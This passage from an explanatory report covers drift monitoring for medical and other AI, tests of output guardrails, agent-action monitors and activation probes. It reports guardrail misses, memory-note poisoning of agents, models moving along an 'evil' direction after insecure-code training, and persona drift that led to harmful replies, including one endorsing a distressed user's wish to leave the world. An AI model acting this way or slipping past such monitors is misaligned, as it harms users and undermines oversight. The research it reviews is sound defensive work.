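These figures allow a rough check of how a control chart would have performed. With limits three standard deviations from the average of the eight earlier weeks, a chart of alerts per 100 patients has an upper limit of 10.3, which the week that began on day 7 exceeds. A chart of the raw number of alerts has a limit of about 1,047 a day. The following week had 1,042 a day, just under the limit, so this chart would have raised its alarm one week after that. Michigan paused the model between three and four weeks after its first COVID-19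 patient, so the nurses were about as fast as the chart of raw counts and about two weeks slower than the chart of alerts per 100 patients. This check relies on hindsight, and a single hospital's figures would be noisier than the total for 24.

Even a fast drift alert would not have shown whether Michigan's model had got worse. Hospitals had cancelled routine surgery, so the remaining patients were sicker on average, and a good model would also have flagged a larger share of them. Wong and colleagues did not measure the model's accuracy, but its extra alerts were a burden whether or not they were correct.

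The alert burden has continued since the pandemic. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026) tested the model's second version on 227,091 hospital stays in four health systems. Many alerts were still false. AUCs ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 across institutions, which is another reason to recalibrate bounds for each hospital.

### Fairness drift in ten years of surgery

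Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging algorithmic bias*, compared models' errors between groups of patients over time, which neither COVID-19 study did. They used data from 1.7 million operations on US military veterans. They trained three models on operations from 2013 to predict which patients would die, develop pneumonia or return to hospital within 30 days. They measured the models' errors every quarter from 2014 to 2023, separately for Black and White patients and for women and men.

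They also ran a second copy of each model with a monitor. ADWIN tracked the calibration error across all patients, and when that error grew, they recalibrated the model if a statistical test supported it. Over ten years this led to two updates of the death model, four of the pneumonia model and six of the readmission model. Four of the twelve updates came in 2014, a year after training, and four more in 2020.

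Without updates, the pneumonia model lost accuracy for both races, but it lost more for Black patients. Updates improved accuracy for both groups but did not close the gap that had opened. The accuracy gap between women and men grew in all three original models. Updates returned it almost to its initial size for readmission, slowed its growth for deaths and made no measurable difference for pneumonia.

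A gap between groups can also shrink because the model got worse for one of them. The pneumonia model's calibration worsened for men and stayed about the same for women, which narrowed the gap. When updates repaired the predictions for men, the gap widened again. A developer who monitored only the gap would have mistaken the decline for progress and the repair for a new problem, which is a good reason to track each group's calibration as well.

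The comparison between women and men also depends on the measure. All three models were more accurate for women from the start, by 9 to 13 percentage points, probably because fewer women had complications, so predicting "no complication" was right more often. But the share of cases the pneumonia model caught was 18 points lower for women than for men. This figure is imprecise, with a confidence interval from 1 to 34 points, because the test data included few women with pneumonia.

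Women accounted for only about 9% of the operations. If the calibration error doubled for them and stayed the same for men, the overall error, which the monitor followed, would rise by only about 9%. Davis and colleagues did not test a monitor for each group, so their study is good evidence that fairness drifts in real data, but it does not show how quickly a monitor would detect that drift. They call the work exploratory because they ran many comparisons without fully correcting for chance.

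### Control charts and second opinions in radiology

The Mayo Clinic monitors AI that its radiologists use every day. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes 17 programs built at the clinic, which together process more than 10,000 scans a week. The team uses control charts and weekly reports to track how often each program runs, how often it fails and how often radiologists use its results.

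Most of the problems the team describes were unrelated to a model's accuracy. Weekly runs of two programs fell to zero. One, which traces nerve fibres in the brain, had stopped receiving scans because someone had changed the description of the scan type. The other, which outlines organs for prostate radiotherapy, had stopped running because of a change in the hospital's computer systems. The clinic retired it because another model could do the same work. In a third case, use rose suddenly because a new user was clicking on the wrong program's results.

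Through much of 2024, a program that outlines arteries in the head and neck failed more and more often. Staff reported the failures one at a time, and each looked different. The link to new CT scanners became clear only in the annual review. Their images were often too large and their slices too thin for the program to process. Without the program's outline, specialists took a median of 44 minutes per case instead of 19.

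These examples come from the team that runs the monitors and include no count of false alarms or missed faults. They are still strong evidence for counting runs and failures, which takes almost no effort and needs no labels. A monitor of accuracy alone would not have detected the two programs that stopped, because a program that receives no scans makes no wrong predictions.

Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026) studied two commercial chest X-ray products in *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*. The researchers, some of whom work for the company that sells the monitoring platform, replayed 898 X-rays at one British hospital trust and 564 at another. For each finding, they used a CUSUM chart to compare the number of positive AI results with the number expected from patients' age and sex. They set the chart to detect a doubling or halving of the odds of a positive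 result.

The charts signalled drift for three findings from one product and one from the other. The study had no right answers to check these results against and no known change for the charts to detect. Each chart had about a 5% chance of a false alarm. Luis and colleagues did not correct for running many charts, and they accept that some signals may be due to chance. The platform's other alerts need similar caution. It flagged 78 of the 898 X-rays as unusual, and most of these had problems such as poor positioning, but the researchers had set the threshold so that slightly under 10% of images would exceed it in any case.

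The trial's monitoring platform deleted its raw data after 30 days. The researchers collected the second trust's data too late, so they have no results on inputs or AI outputs from that trust. A developer investigating an alert months later would also find the raw data deleted.

Hospitals usually cannot inspect how a commercial AI product works, but they can compare its answers with those of other models. In *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI*, Fang, Johnston and colleagues (2025) trained five models to detect bleeding in the brain and ran them alongside a product cleared by the US regulator. The table shows the results for 2,919 CT studies.

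| | Product correct | Product wrong |
|---|---|---|
| All five models agreed with it | 1,479 | 138 |
| At least one disagreed | 848 | 454 |

Alerting on any disagreement would catch 77% of the product's errors but also flag 36% of its correct answers, so the researchers used stricter rules. For example, when the product reported no bleeding, they flagged the case only if all five models disagreed with it. The benefit still depended on how common bleeding was. Where 30% of patients had it, the gain in accuracy on those "no bleeding" answers outweighed the false alarms. Where 5% had it, the relative gain was 0.41% and the false-alarm rate was 1.4%.

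These results concern single cases. Fang and colleagues suggest that a lasting change in the level of agreement could also reveal drift, but they did not test this. The 138 shared errors are a reason for caution. Most involved very faint bleeding or features that closely resembled it, and if such cases became more common, the product could get worse while all six models continued to agree.

### Failing disks and fashion reviews

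Labelling data can take a lot of work outside medicine too. In *McUDI*, Poenaru-Olaru, Cruz and colleagues (2024) studied models that predict failures in large computer systems, where engineers may have to work out what went wrong before they can label a case. They used 29 days of records from Google's computing clusters and a year of hard disk records from the storage company Backblaze.

McUDI applies the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test only to the features that matter most to the model, so changes in the others do not trigger an alert. On the disk data, it raised fewer false alarms than the same test on all features. Retraining the models only after an alert gave similar performance to regular retraining and required about 30,000 fewer labels for the Google data and 260,000 fewer for the disk data.

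The researchers decided which alerts were correct by training a model on one period, testing it on the next and counting any statistically significant change in its error rate as drift. With 500,000 cases in each period and an error rate of 1%, a rise of 0.04 percentage points would count as drift, so some of the drifts in such a test may be too small for an engineer to care about.

The savings may not carry over to other systems. *Monitoring and Maintaining Machine Learning Models Against Concept Drift* (Poenaru-Olaru, 2026), a dissertation that includes related work on failure prediction, concludes that how useful drift alerts are as a signal to retrain depends on the dataset. For models that forecast demand or look for anomalies over time, retraining after an alert sometimes gave lower accuracy than retraining on a schedule.

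Another Delft thesis, *Balancing Efficiency and Sensitivity in Embedding-Based Concept Drift Detection for Deep Learning* (Bruin, 2025), reports that some drift signals came an average of 87 days before a recommender's performance fell. Bruin ran about 110,000 public Amazon reviews of fashion products, in date order, through a model trained for the thesis, which predicted whether each review would be positive. The reviews and their changes over time are real, but no shop was using this model. The thesis nevertheless describes the recommender as a deployed system with eight years of data.

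The early signals came from measuring how far new cases had moved from the old average in the model's internal representation. Measures that compared whole distributions crossed the same bound of 0.25 about 34 days after performance had begun to fall. This difference depends heavily on the bound, because the two kinds of measure rise at different speeds. In April 2021, just before the decline, the distance measures were above 0.40 while one of the distribution measures was below 0.10. A lower bound for the distribution measures would have produced earlier alerts.

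The distance measures also raised more false alarms. A monitor that raises alerts often is more likely to have raised one before any given fall in performance, so the 87 days' warning means little without the number of false alarms. Bruin recommends distance measures for early warning and distribution measures for steadier tracking. That is sensible, but a test of one model on one stream of reviews does not show that other developers can expect three months' notice.

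### Do 91% of models degrade?

People who argue for monitoring often say that 91% of machine-learning models get worse over time. The figure comes from *Temporal quality degradation in AI models* (2022), in which Vela, Sharp and colleagues tested four common kinds of model on 32 datasets and observed degradation in 91% of the 128 combinations.

None of the 128 was a deployed system. For each combination, the team ran 20,000 simulations in which a model learned from one year of data and then made predictions for a randomly chosen later date without any retraining. They divided the later error by the error at the start:

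$$E_{\text{rel}} = \frac{\text{mean squared error at the later date}}{\text{mean squared error just after training}}$$

A value of 2 means the error has doubled. The main text gives no minimum increase that counts as degradation, so the 91% may include small declines as well as severe ones.

The datasets also cover a narrow range. Fifteen concern flight delays at US airports, eleven the next day's share prices, four waiting times at hospital clinics and two the weather in Basel. All the models predicted a number, so the study did not test classifiers or language models. *High Time for Pathology AI* (2026), a review of AI for examining tissue samples, cites the figure with a warning that it does not estimate how many pathology tools will degrade. The same warning applies to AI systems in general. More accurately, 91% of 128 model-dataset combinations showed some degradation in simulations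 without retraining.

On one dataset, a neural network worked well for a year and then deteriorated sharply, while a simple linear model stayed accurate. Some models kept a steady median error while their predictions became much less consistent, a change that a monitor tracking only the median would miss. Others had errors that rose and fell every year even though the data had no visible seasonal pattern. Because the data alone did not show which models would fail, Vela and colleagues recommend measuring errors as often as possible and alerting users when they exceed an acceptable limit.

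## Tests of guardrails that judge language-model outputs

Measuring a chatbot's errors requires a guardrail that judges each reply, and the guardrail also makes mistakes. If its error rates depend on the kind of text it judges, the number of chatbot errors it counts can shift even though the chatbot hasn't changed, or stay the same despite a real change.

### Five ways to judge a reply

The simplest guardrail is a pattern rule, which searches for text in a fixed format, such as 16 digits in groups of four. It is fast and gives the same result every time, but it can match an order number as well as a card number. Some rules therefore also require a word such as "card" or "payment" nearby.

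A trained detector of personal data learns to use the words around each token. It scores every token for each category, such as passport number or email address, and joins neighbouring tokens with high scores into one item. A safety classifier also learns from labelled examples, but it usually gives the whole text a single score for a category such as violence or self-harm, and the developer chooses the cut-off.

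A source check compares the reply with the documents behind it. *Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (2026) describes a simple check that extracts values from the reply, looks for exact or near matches in the source, checks the arithmetic and combines the results into one score. This method suits doses and dates better than paraphrased advice. *Grounding Probes* (Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski, 2026) instead describes giving the source, the question and the reply to a separate "observer" model and training a small classifier on that model's internal numbers. Because the observer isn't the model that wrote the reply, the method also works on replies from closed models. One classifier worked on answers from six models, and leaving a model's answers out of the training data lowered the AUC by only about 0.02.

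The fifth kind is a judge model, like the clinic's. It reads a written policy together with the text, so the developer can change the rules without retraining anything. The judge in Uber's *Persona Guardrail*, for example, reads a list of what a customer-service agent may and may not do, then outputs a single token, "allow" or "block".

### Personal data

Hsu and Berlin (2026), in *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels*, compared four detectors of personal data, including one they had built at Cisco. They set each detector's thresholds so that, for any one category of data, it wrongly flagged at most 0.1% of 100,000 real chatbot conversations. They then measured how much personal data each detector found in two synthetic datasets, Nemotron and AI4Privacy. NVIDIA's detector, trained on a different part of Nemotron, found 98% of the social security numbers in Nemotron but only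 49% in AI4Privacy. The Cisco detector, trained on 77 datasets, found 99% in Nemotron and 92% in AI4Privacy. For several kinds of number in AI4Privacy, the Cisco detector found at least 97% in each of six European languages but only about 65% in Hindi and Telugu.

These figures depend heavily on what counts as personal data. In AI4Privacy's original labels, the code in "Don't forget to bring your YV9022888!" is a passport number. Hsu and Berlin had a language model relabel both datasets under stricter definitions, and the code no longer counts because nothing in the example mentions a passport. The Cisco detector's score falls from 92% to 24% when the same output is compared with the original labels. Two other language models agreed with the new labels in about 70% of the disputed AI4Privacy cases they checked. The Cisco detector also had the advantage of being trained on labels written under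 the same definitions. NVIDIA's detector did much worse on AI4Privacy with either set of labels.

The 0.1% limit applies to each category separately, so the Cisco detector, which has 12 categories, could wrongly flag up to 1.2% of texts. At the clinic, that would be up to 24 false alarms a day.

Zafar and Nowaczyk (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, tested how messy text affects the detection of personal data. They wrote 100 tidy examples and 560 with typos, abbreviations, missing punctuation or a mixture of languages. The table shows the share of personal data each detector found and the share of its flags that were correct. The scores cover only the kinds of data each detector supports.

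| Detector | Found, tidy text | Found, messy text | Flags correct, tidy text | Flags correct, messy text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| spaCy, a trained tagger | 85.3% | 70.6% | 67.8% | 67.6% |
| Presidio, pattern rules plus a tagger | 89.3% | 78.0% | 75.5% | 74.4% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model | 91.7% | 78.7% | 92.5% | 92.0% |

A developer who read only the flagged items would notice almost nothing, because the flags were about as accurate as before. Suppose the clinic uses the language model to scan patients' messages, and more patients start typing hurriedly on their phones. The number of flags for every 100 items of personal data would fall from about 92 to 79, which would look like an improvement in privacy.

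The detectors also failed in different ways. Presidio found every social security number in both sets, because the format is fixed. The language model found only 54% of the credit card numbers in messy text and often labelled them as social security numbers instead. If the clinic blocks one category and only logs the other, it would handle the mislabelled numbers incorrectly.

Detectors can do poorly on other data even when an identifier has a fixed format. On *PIIBench* (2026), which mixes ten sources, Presidio's F1 score for social security numbers was 0.02, though the test had only 16 of them. (F1 combines the share found with the share of flags that are correct, and 1 is perfect.) *REDACT* (2026) reports that Presidio found 7% of the most sensitive items in a multilingual test, compared with 74% for GPT-4.1 and 77% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. In *Utility-Preserving De-Identification for Math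 Tutoring* (2026), Presidio found 75% of the personal data in maths lessons, but only a quarter of its flags were correct because it mistook numbers in the maths for identifiers. Doses and test results might well cause the same mistakes at a clinic. On medical text, the best detector in *GLiNER2-PII* (2026) found 68% of the personal data.

### Answers and their sources

Tests of accuracy are hard to compare because researchers use "hallucination" for two different faults. Belikova and Rykov (2026), in *Mycelium*, distinguish between claims unsupported by the given source and claims that are false. For example, a reply that repeats a clinic's outdated fasting leaflet is supported by its source but false.

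A detector's score also depends on the scoring rule. Belikova and Rykov took passages that one person had marked as hallucinated and scored them against the majority view of the other people who had read the same answers. The average score was 0.29 when the boundaries had to match exactly and 0.65 when overlapping characters counted. A detector that marked exactly what a careful person marks could therefore look poor under the first rule and decent under the second.

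RAGTruth, a common test set for source checks, contains answers from GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Mistral and Llama 2 to questions, requests for summaries and requests to describe data. People marked every passage that the source contradicted or didn't support. The test portion has 2,700 answers. *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports that 34.9% of the test answers had a marked error and that its detector missed 203 of these. Of the answers the detector flagged, 80.8% had an error. For 2,700 answers, that works out to a detection rate of about 78% and a false-alarm rate of about 10%.

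The 80.8% would not hold in the clinic, even if both of those rates did. If only 2% of the assistant's replies contained an unsupported statement, most flags would be false alarms from the other 98%, and about 14% of flags would be correct. The paper also used only one benchmark, so there is no evidence that the rates would hold on medical advice.

Some detectors score high because of how a benchmark was built. *PARALLAX* (2026) describes test sets, such as HaluEval, that put ready-made answers into the prompt, so a detector can succeed by picking up on wording. A method that used only the wording did no better than chance on benchmarks where the model wrote its answers freely.

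### Harmful content and hate speech

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *HoloAegis*, tested one safety guardrail on several benchmarks, and its results varied enormously. HoloAegis turns each text into a list of 384 numbers, so that similar texts get similar lists. In advance, it groups labelled examples into up to 300 typical safe points and 300 typical unsafe ones, called anchors. For a new text $q$, it measures the distance to a set of anchors $A$ as

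$$U(q; A) = -\tau \log\left(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{a \in N_k(q, A)} e^{(q \cdot a - 1)/\tau}\right)$$

where $N_k(q, A)$ is the set of the $k = 10$ nearest anchors and $q \cdot a$ is their similarity to the text, which equals 1 for a perfect match. With $\tau$ at 0.05, an anchor with a similarity of 0.9 counts about seven times as much as one with 0.8. The safety score is the distance to the unsafe anchors minus the distance to the safe ones.

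On ToxicChat, a benchmark of toxic and harmless messages to a chatbot, HoloAegis had an AUC of 0.958. When it caught 90% of the toxic messages, it also wrongly flagged about 10.8% of the harmless ones. On XSTest, which includes harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as "How do I kill head lice?", its AUC was 0.625, not far above the 0.5 expected from chance. The anchors came from labelled examples in the same benchmark, so unfamiliar text doesn't explain the weak result. Using more anchors lowered the AUC, which was 0.731 with 30 per set. The more likely cause is that the method mostly measures wording, and a harmless request about killing is worded much like a harmful one.

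Li and colleagues also ran two language-model guardrails on the same test cases. These are the AUCs:

| Benchmark | HoloAegis | ShieldGemma (2 billion parameters) | WildGuard (7 billion parameters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat, 1,500 cases | 0.962 | 0.862 | 0.963 |
| XSTest, 225 cases | 0.625 | 0.798 | 0.982 |
| HarmBench, 320 cases | 0.987 | 0.340 | 0.789 |

ShieldGemma did worse than chance on HarmBench, which includes requests for help with phishing and copyright violations that ShieldGemma's list of harms doesn't cover. The researchers also tried combining two guardrails by sending HoloAegis's uncertain cases to WildGuard. This raised the AUC on XSTest to 0.94, but only by sending 96% of the cases to WildGuard. On HarmBench, it lowered the AUC from 0.99 to 0.84. The researchers recommend choosing a guardrail for each subject in advance, based on how well each guardrail performs on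 that subject.

A guardrail can also do well on a benchmark it wasn't trained on. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) describes a classifier trained on WildGuardMix and tested on a different dataset, XSTest, where it had an F1 score of 95.26% and wrongly flagged 4% of the harmless prompts. The developer can't predict the size of the drop just from knowing that the text is new, and so has to measure it.

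For bias, the closest result to a test of this kind is HoloAegis's AUC of 0.885 for hate and harassment on the BeaverTails dataset. If the scores of hateful and harmless prompts followed two bell curves of equal width, HoloAegis would catch about 66% of the hateful prompts at a 10% false-alarm rate, or 26% at a 1% rate. The labels are imperfect because people judged the replies, while HoloAegis read the prompts. The result replaces a breakdown by subject in the paper's first version, which Li and colleagues withdrew because they could not trace the breakdown's numbers to experimental records.

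Detecting hate speech is a small part of detecting bias. A hate-speech classifier would pass every polite reply, so the clinic would still need to compare invitation rates between language groups.

### What Uber's guardrail lets through

Uber reports that in production Persona Guardrail has a false-block rate below 1% and a false-allow rate below 2%. On the company's own benchmark of 2,180 messages, the best version let through 4.7% of the messages it should have blocked and blocked 3.6% of the legitimate ones. A judge with only a general description of each agent let through 25% of the messages it should have blocked, mainly because it caught just 57% of the harmless requests outside the agent's job. That figure rose to 93.5% when the judge had a refined list of permitted requests.

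The benchmark is biased towards the guardrail because the benchmark's labels follow the same list of permitted requests that the guardrail enforces. Results were worse in a test Uber used to choose the model. In that test, the model Uber deployed wrongly approved 15% of a set of hostile requests to one of the company's production agents.

A company can find false blocks by reading the blocked requests, and users may also complain about them. False allows are harder to find because they are mixed in with everything else the guardrail allowed. Uber gives the interaction to a stronger judge model without showing it the guardrail's decision. Reviewers then settle the cases where the judge and the guardrail disagree, and also check a sample of those where they agree. Only that sample can reveal errors that both models make. If reviewers read one agreement in 1,000, each false allow they find there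 represents about 1,000 among all the agreements.

The amount of labelling needed depends on how rare bad requests are. Suppose 1% of requests deserve blocking. To show with 95% confidence that the guardrail misses fewer than 2% of these, reviewers would need about 150 of them with no misses, which means labelling about 15,000 requests chosen at random. If the guardrail missed one, they would need about 240 bad requests.

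A false-allow rate also depends on its denominator. On the benchmark, Uber divides false allows by all the messages that the guardrail should have blocked. If a company divided by all its traffic instead, and 1% of that traffic was bad, a guardrail that allowed everything would have a false-allow rate of 1%.

### Why a count of flags is a poor drift signal

The number of replies the clinic's safety classifier flags has the same weakness as the leak detector's count, so the clinic can't skip the labels and watch that number instead. Suppose 0.1% of replies are harmful, and the classifier catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It then flags 1.09% of all replies, and only about one flag in twelve is correct. The table shows what happens when something changes.

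| Situation | Harmful replies | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Replies flagged | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.1% | 90% | 1% | 1.09% | 8.3% |
| Harm doubles | 0.2% | 90% | 1% | 1.18% | 15.3% |
| False alarms rise slightly | 0.1% | 90% | 1.1% | 1.19% | 7.6% |
| Harm doubles and detection halves | 0.2% | 45% | 1% | 1.09% | 8.3% |

At 2,000 replies a day, doubling the rate of harmful replies would add fewer than two flags to a daily count of about 22, which already varies by four or five. With a one-sided 5% test, the clinic would need about 86,000 replies, or 43 days of traffic, for an 80% chance of detecting the rise. Even then, it couldn't tell whether the assistant was producing twice as many harmful replies or the classifier was flagging slightly more harmless ones, which a change in patients' vocabulary could easily cause.

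Reading the flagged replies distinguishes a doubling of harm, which raises the share of correct flags from 8.3% to 15.3%, from an increase in false alarms, which lowers it. An 80% chance of detecting the doubling requires about 116 flags, or roughly five days' worth, which is a manageable number for a nurse to review.

It does not help in the last row, where both the number of flags and the share that are correct stay the same. To find that change, someone has to read replies that the classifier did not flag. About one unflagged reply in 900 would be harmful, compared with one in 9,900 at the start. A random sample of 2,700 unflagged replies would therefore contain about three harmful ones, whereas at the start it would probably have contained none.

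A developer who knows the classifier's error rates can correct the count by reversing the earlier formula for the leak detector. With $q$ as the share of replies flagged, $r$ as the detection rate and $f$ as the false-alarm rate, the estimated share of harmful replies is

$$\hat{\pi} = \frac{q - f}{r - f}$$

With the starting figures, this gives $(0.0109 - 0.01)/(0.90 - 0.01)$, or about 0.1%. Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it for language-model judges.

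The correction needs an audit in which people label a set of replies without seeing which ones the classifier flagged. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) estimates $r$ as the share of the harmful replies that the classifier flagged, and $f$ as the share of the harmless replies that it flagged. Because harmful replies are so rare, the audit usually has to include extra ones from past incidents or written tests. These extra replies have the same drawback as the planted patient records.

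The audit needs a very large sample when the harm is rare. With 10,000 harmless replies, the standard error of $f$ is 0.1 percentage points, which is as large as the harm rate. Narrowing the final estimate to within 0.05 points either way would take about 190,000 harmless replies. An error of 0.1 points in $f$ would hardly matter for a fault that affects 20% of replies, so the formula is much more useful for common faults.

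A weak classifier makes the problem worse. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that the variance of the corrected estimate grows as $1/J^2$, where $J$ is $r - f$. If a judge catches 60% of bad replies and wrongly flags 30% of good ones, $J$ is 0.3, and any error in the flag rate more than triples in the corrected estimate. The paper also warns of large bias when the audit no longer matches the data. This is a serious weakness in a drift monitor, because drift makes old audits out of date. If the false-alarm rate has risen to 1.1% and the developer still enters 1%, the formula gives a harm rate of 0.21%, wrongly indicating that the rate has doubled. The clinic would need to repeat the audit after every update to the assistant or the classifier, and whenever patients' questions change noticeably.

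### Monitors for conversations and agents

Some guardrails follow a whole conversation or an agent's series of actions, and their developers often say that these guardrails detect "drift". The developers don't all mean the same thing by the word, and most don't mean a lasting change after release.

An add-on to HoloAegis keeps two running averages of a conversation's content, one that changes quickly and one that changes slowly. It raises an alert when the two averages diverge, so drift here means a change of subject or tone within one conversation. On 496 conversations, the method had an AUC of 0.730 for identifying those leading towards harm, compared with 0.656 for a check of the last message alone. The confidence intervals overlap, and Li and colleagues call the result promising rather than decisive.

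*DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) treats drift as risk that builds up over an agent's actions. An agent might find an internal file, move it to a shared folder and then create a public link. Each step looks routine, but together they expose confidential data. The guardrail keeps a compact summary of the run so far, predicts the state after the next action and produces two scores, one for immediate danger and one for accumulating risk. The researchers set the main threshold by taking the highest combined score from each of a set of safe runs and choosing a value that only a small share of those scores exceeded.

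They trained DreamGuard and set its bounds on one benchmark, SafetyDrift, then used the same bounds on three others.

| Benchmark | Unsafe runs detected | Safe runs wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| SafetyDrift, separate test runs | 96.3% | 3.7% |
| ASSE-Security | 77.2% | 9.8% |
| Agent Security Bench | 74.2% | 13.6% |
| AgentDojo | 76.9% | 29.4% |

Detection fell partly because the task differs, since the other three benchmarks mostly contain immediate dangers and SafetyDrift contains gradual ones. The false alarms are a clearer warning, and Lin and colleagues suggest recalibrating the bounds on data from the setting where the guardrail will be used. The 3.7% false-alarm rate is also uncertain. Every false-alarm rate they list for SafetyDrift is a multiple of 1/27, so the test probably had about 27 safe runs, and one false alarm in 27 is compatible with a true rate of up to 19%.

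In *DriftGuard*, Pan, Chen and colleagues (2026) study agents that store notes from earlier tasks and look them up later. A stored note with a wrong payment address, for example, could affect every booking that uses it. The researchers count a note as causing drift if cleaning it up changes the agent's next action, prevents a successful attack or a rule violation, or lets a failed task succeed. To test this, they replay each task with the original note and with a cleaned version, repeat this three times, and take the majority result. Since replaying tasks is too slow for live use, they train a model to predict the outcome from the information available to the agent before it acts.

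The researchers tested DriftGuard on three benchmarks with planted notes and three agents. At a 10% false-alarm rate, it found between 48% and 73% of the notes that caused drift. Only 3% to 11% of the notes the agents looked up caused drift, so at that setting between one flag in nine and nearly half would be correct. The language models used for comparison did worse in every test. Any change in an agent's next action counts as drift, so even a correct flag doesn't always indicate harm.

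RiskGate, the monitor proposed in *Governing What You Cannot Observe*, comes closest to drift as a lasting change. It compares an agent's last 300 transaction outcomes and last 200 tool calls with a baseline, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

$$D = \sum_k p_k \log_2 \frac{p_k}{q_k}$$

Here $p_k$ is the recent share of outcome or tool $k$, and $q_k$ is its share in the baseline. PSI is the sum of this divergence in both directions, apart from the base of the logarithm. To set each bound, RiskGate simulates 5,000 windows from the baseline and takes the value that only 0.5% of them exceed. With two measures, this keeps the chance of a false alarm at any one check to about 1%.

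Suppose the clinic gives an agent access to its calendar, and 80% of the agent's tool calls look up appointments, 15% move them and 5% cancel them. For 200 calls, the bound is about 0.038. If cancellations double to 10% and look-ups fall to 75%, the divergence is about 0.030, so the monitor would usually not raise an alert, but it usually would if cancellations tripled. The simulation treats calls as independent, whereas an agent's calls come in sequences, so the real false-alarm rate would probably be above 1%.

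RiskGate also tests for bias by comparing how often it blocks actions for one group of customers with how often it blocks them for everyone else. But the paper supports both tests with worked examples and leaves experiments for later, so RiskGate has no measured detection rate for drift or bias.

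## Tests of monitors that read a model's internal state

A guardrail inside a language model reads the model's activations instead of its text. It can be a probe trained on labelled examples or a measure of how strongly a trait such as flattery is present. Unlike D3M's uncertainty layer, both are designed to detect something the developer has defined.

### Finding the direction of a trait

To measure flattery, a developer can tell the model to flatter in one set of replies and to be frank in another. The developer averages the activations in each set and subtracts one average from the other:

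$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{flattering}} - \bar{h}_{\text{frank}}$$

The result, $v$, is a direction. For a new reply with activations $h$, the monitor computes the projection, which is how far the reply lies along that direction:

$$s = \frac{h \cdot v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

Suppose a model computed only two numbers per token instead of thousands. If flattering replies average $(5, 4)$ and frank ones average $(2, 0)$, then $v = (3, 4)$, which has length 5. The flattering average scores $(15 + 16)/5 = 6.2$ and the frank average scores 1.2. A new reply at $(4, 3)$ scores 4.8, which is closer to the flattering average. A reply at $(8, 0)$ gets the same score, because movement at right angles to $v$ does not change the projection. The monitor therefore does not detect changes unrelated to flattery, including harmful ones.

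In 2025, Chen, Arditi and colleagues named such directions "persona vectors" in work with the AI company Anthropic. Their method needs only a plain-language description of the trait, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) report in *The Assistant Axis* that the traits included sycophancy, ethical alignment and a tendency to make things up, and that the vectors could detect shifts in behaviour caused by further training.

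Further training can change more than the developer intended. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) discusses models that learned to write insecure code and also moved along an "evil" direction, which affected their behaviour in other contexts. A developer who tested only the code would miss this shift, but projecting the model's internal state onto that direction could reveal it. However, the researchers chose training that would cause a shift, so such experiments don't measure how often the projection would raise a false alarm after an ordinary update.

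The directions for some traits are also hard to find. In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026), the standard method could not extract the direction for one trait, so the researchers had to take it from a related version of the model.

### Drift away from the assistant character

Lu and colleagues looked for a more general measure of how far a model's current character is from its usual one. They had three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, play 275 roles, such as a consultant, a jester and a ghost. Each model gave 1,200 replies per role. They averaged the activations for each role, took the mean of those averages, and subtracted it from the average for the model's ordinary replies. They call the resulting direction the Assistant Axis. A high projection onto this axis means the model is behaving like its usual assistant.

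Other language models then played the user in 100 conversations on each of four subjects. The tested models stayed close to the assistant character when they helped with coding or writing, but moved away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. This drift happened within single conversations and was not a lasting change after release.

A clinic could look for a lasting change by averaging the projection over all its conversations, but the average would also depend on what patients write. In the experiments, the user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis. If more distressed patients wrote in winter, the average could fall without any change in the assistant. Sending the assistant the same test messages every week would help separate the two causes.

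The projection is also an imperfect guide to harm. Lu and colleagues gave Qwen a role in the first turn of a conversation and asked a harmful question in the second. The further the first reply was from the assistant character, the more often the second reply was harmful, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52 across their tests. Squaring these suggests that the projection accounted for about 15% to 27% of the variation. The angel and demon roles were about equally far from the assistant character, but the demon role produced more harmful replies.

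The axis can also serve as a control. Lu and colleagues set a minimum projection $\tau$ and corrected the activations whenever they fell below it:

$$h \leftarrow h - v \cdot \min(h \cdot v - \tau,\ 0)$$

Here $v$ has length 1. If the minimum is 5 and the projection is 3, the formula adds $2v$ and raises the projection to 5. If the projection is already 6, nothing changes. The researchers set the minimum close to the average for ordinary assistant replies and applied it in several layers at once.

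In Qwen and Llama, this limit cut harmful replies by nearly 60% on prompts that told the model to adopt a harmful character. Scores for following instructions, general knowledge, maths and emotional intelligence did not fall. In one simulated conversation, Llama's original reply had endorsed a distressed user's wish to leave the world behind. With the limit in place, its reply acknowledged the distress and suggested talking to other people.

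The 60% figure is probably optimistic because the researchers used the same tests to choose the best of many settings. Without the limit, the three models gave harmful replies to between 65% and 89% of these prompts, so after a 60% cut they would still give harmful replies to more than a quarter. None was among the most capable models of its time, and none was using step-by-step reasoning.

### Probes compared with judge models

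*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) trained probes to recognise conversations in which a bad reply could do serious damage. It trained them on synthetic examples and tested them on other data, including medical notes, doctor-patient conversations, and messages about mental health. A probe on Llama 3.3 70B needed about a millionth of the computing power of a judge model. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the probe caught 43% of the high-stakes cases, compared with 55% for the best judge.

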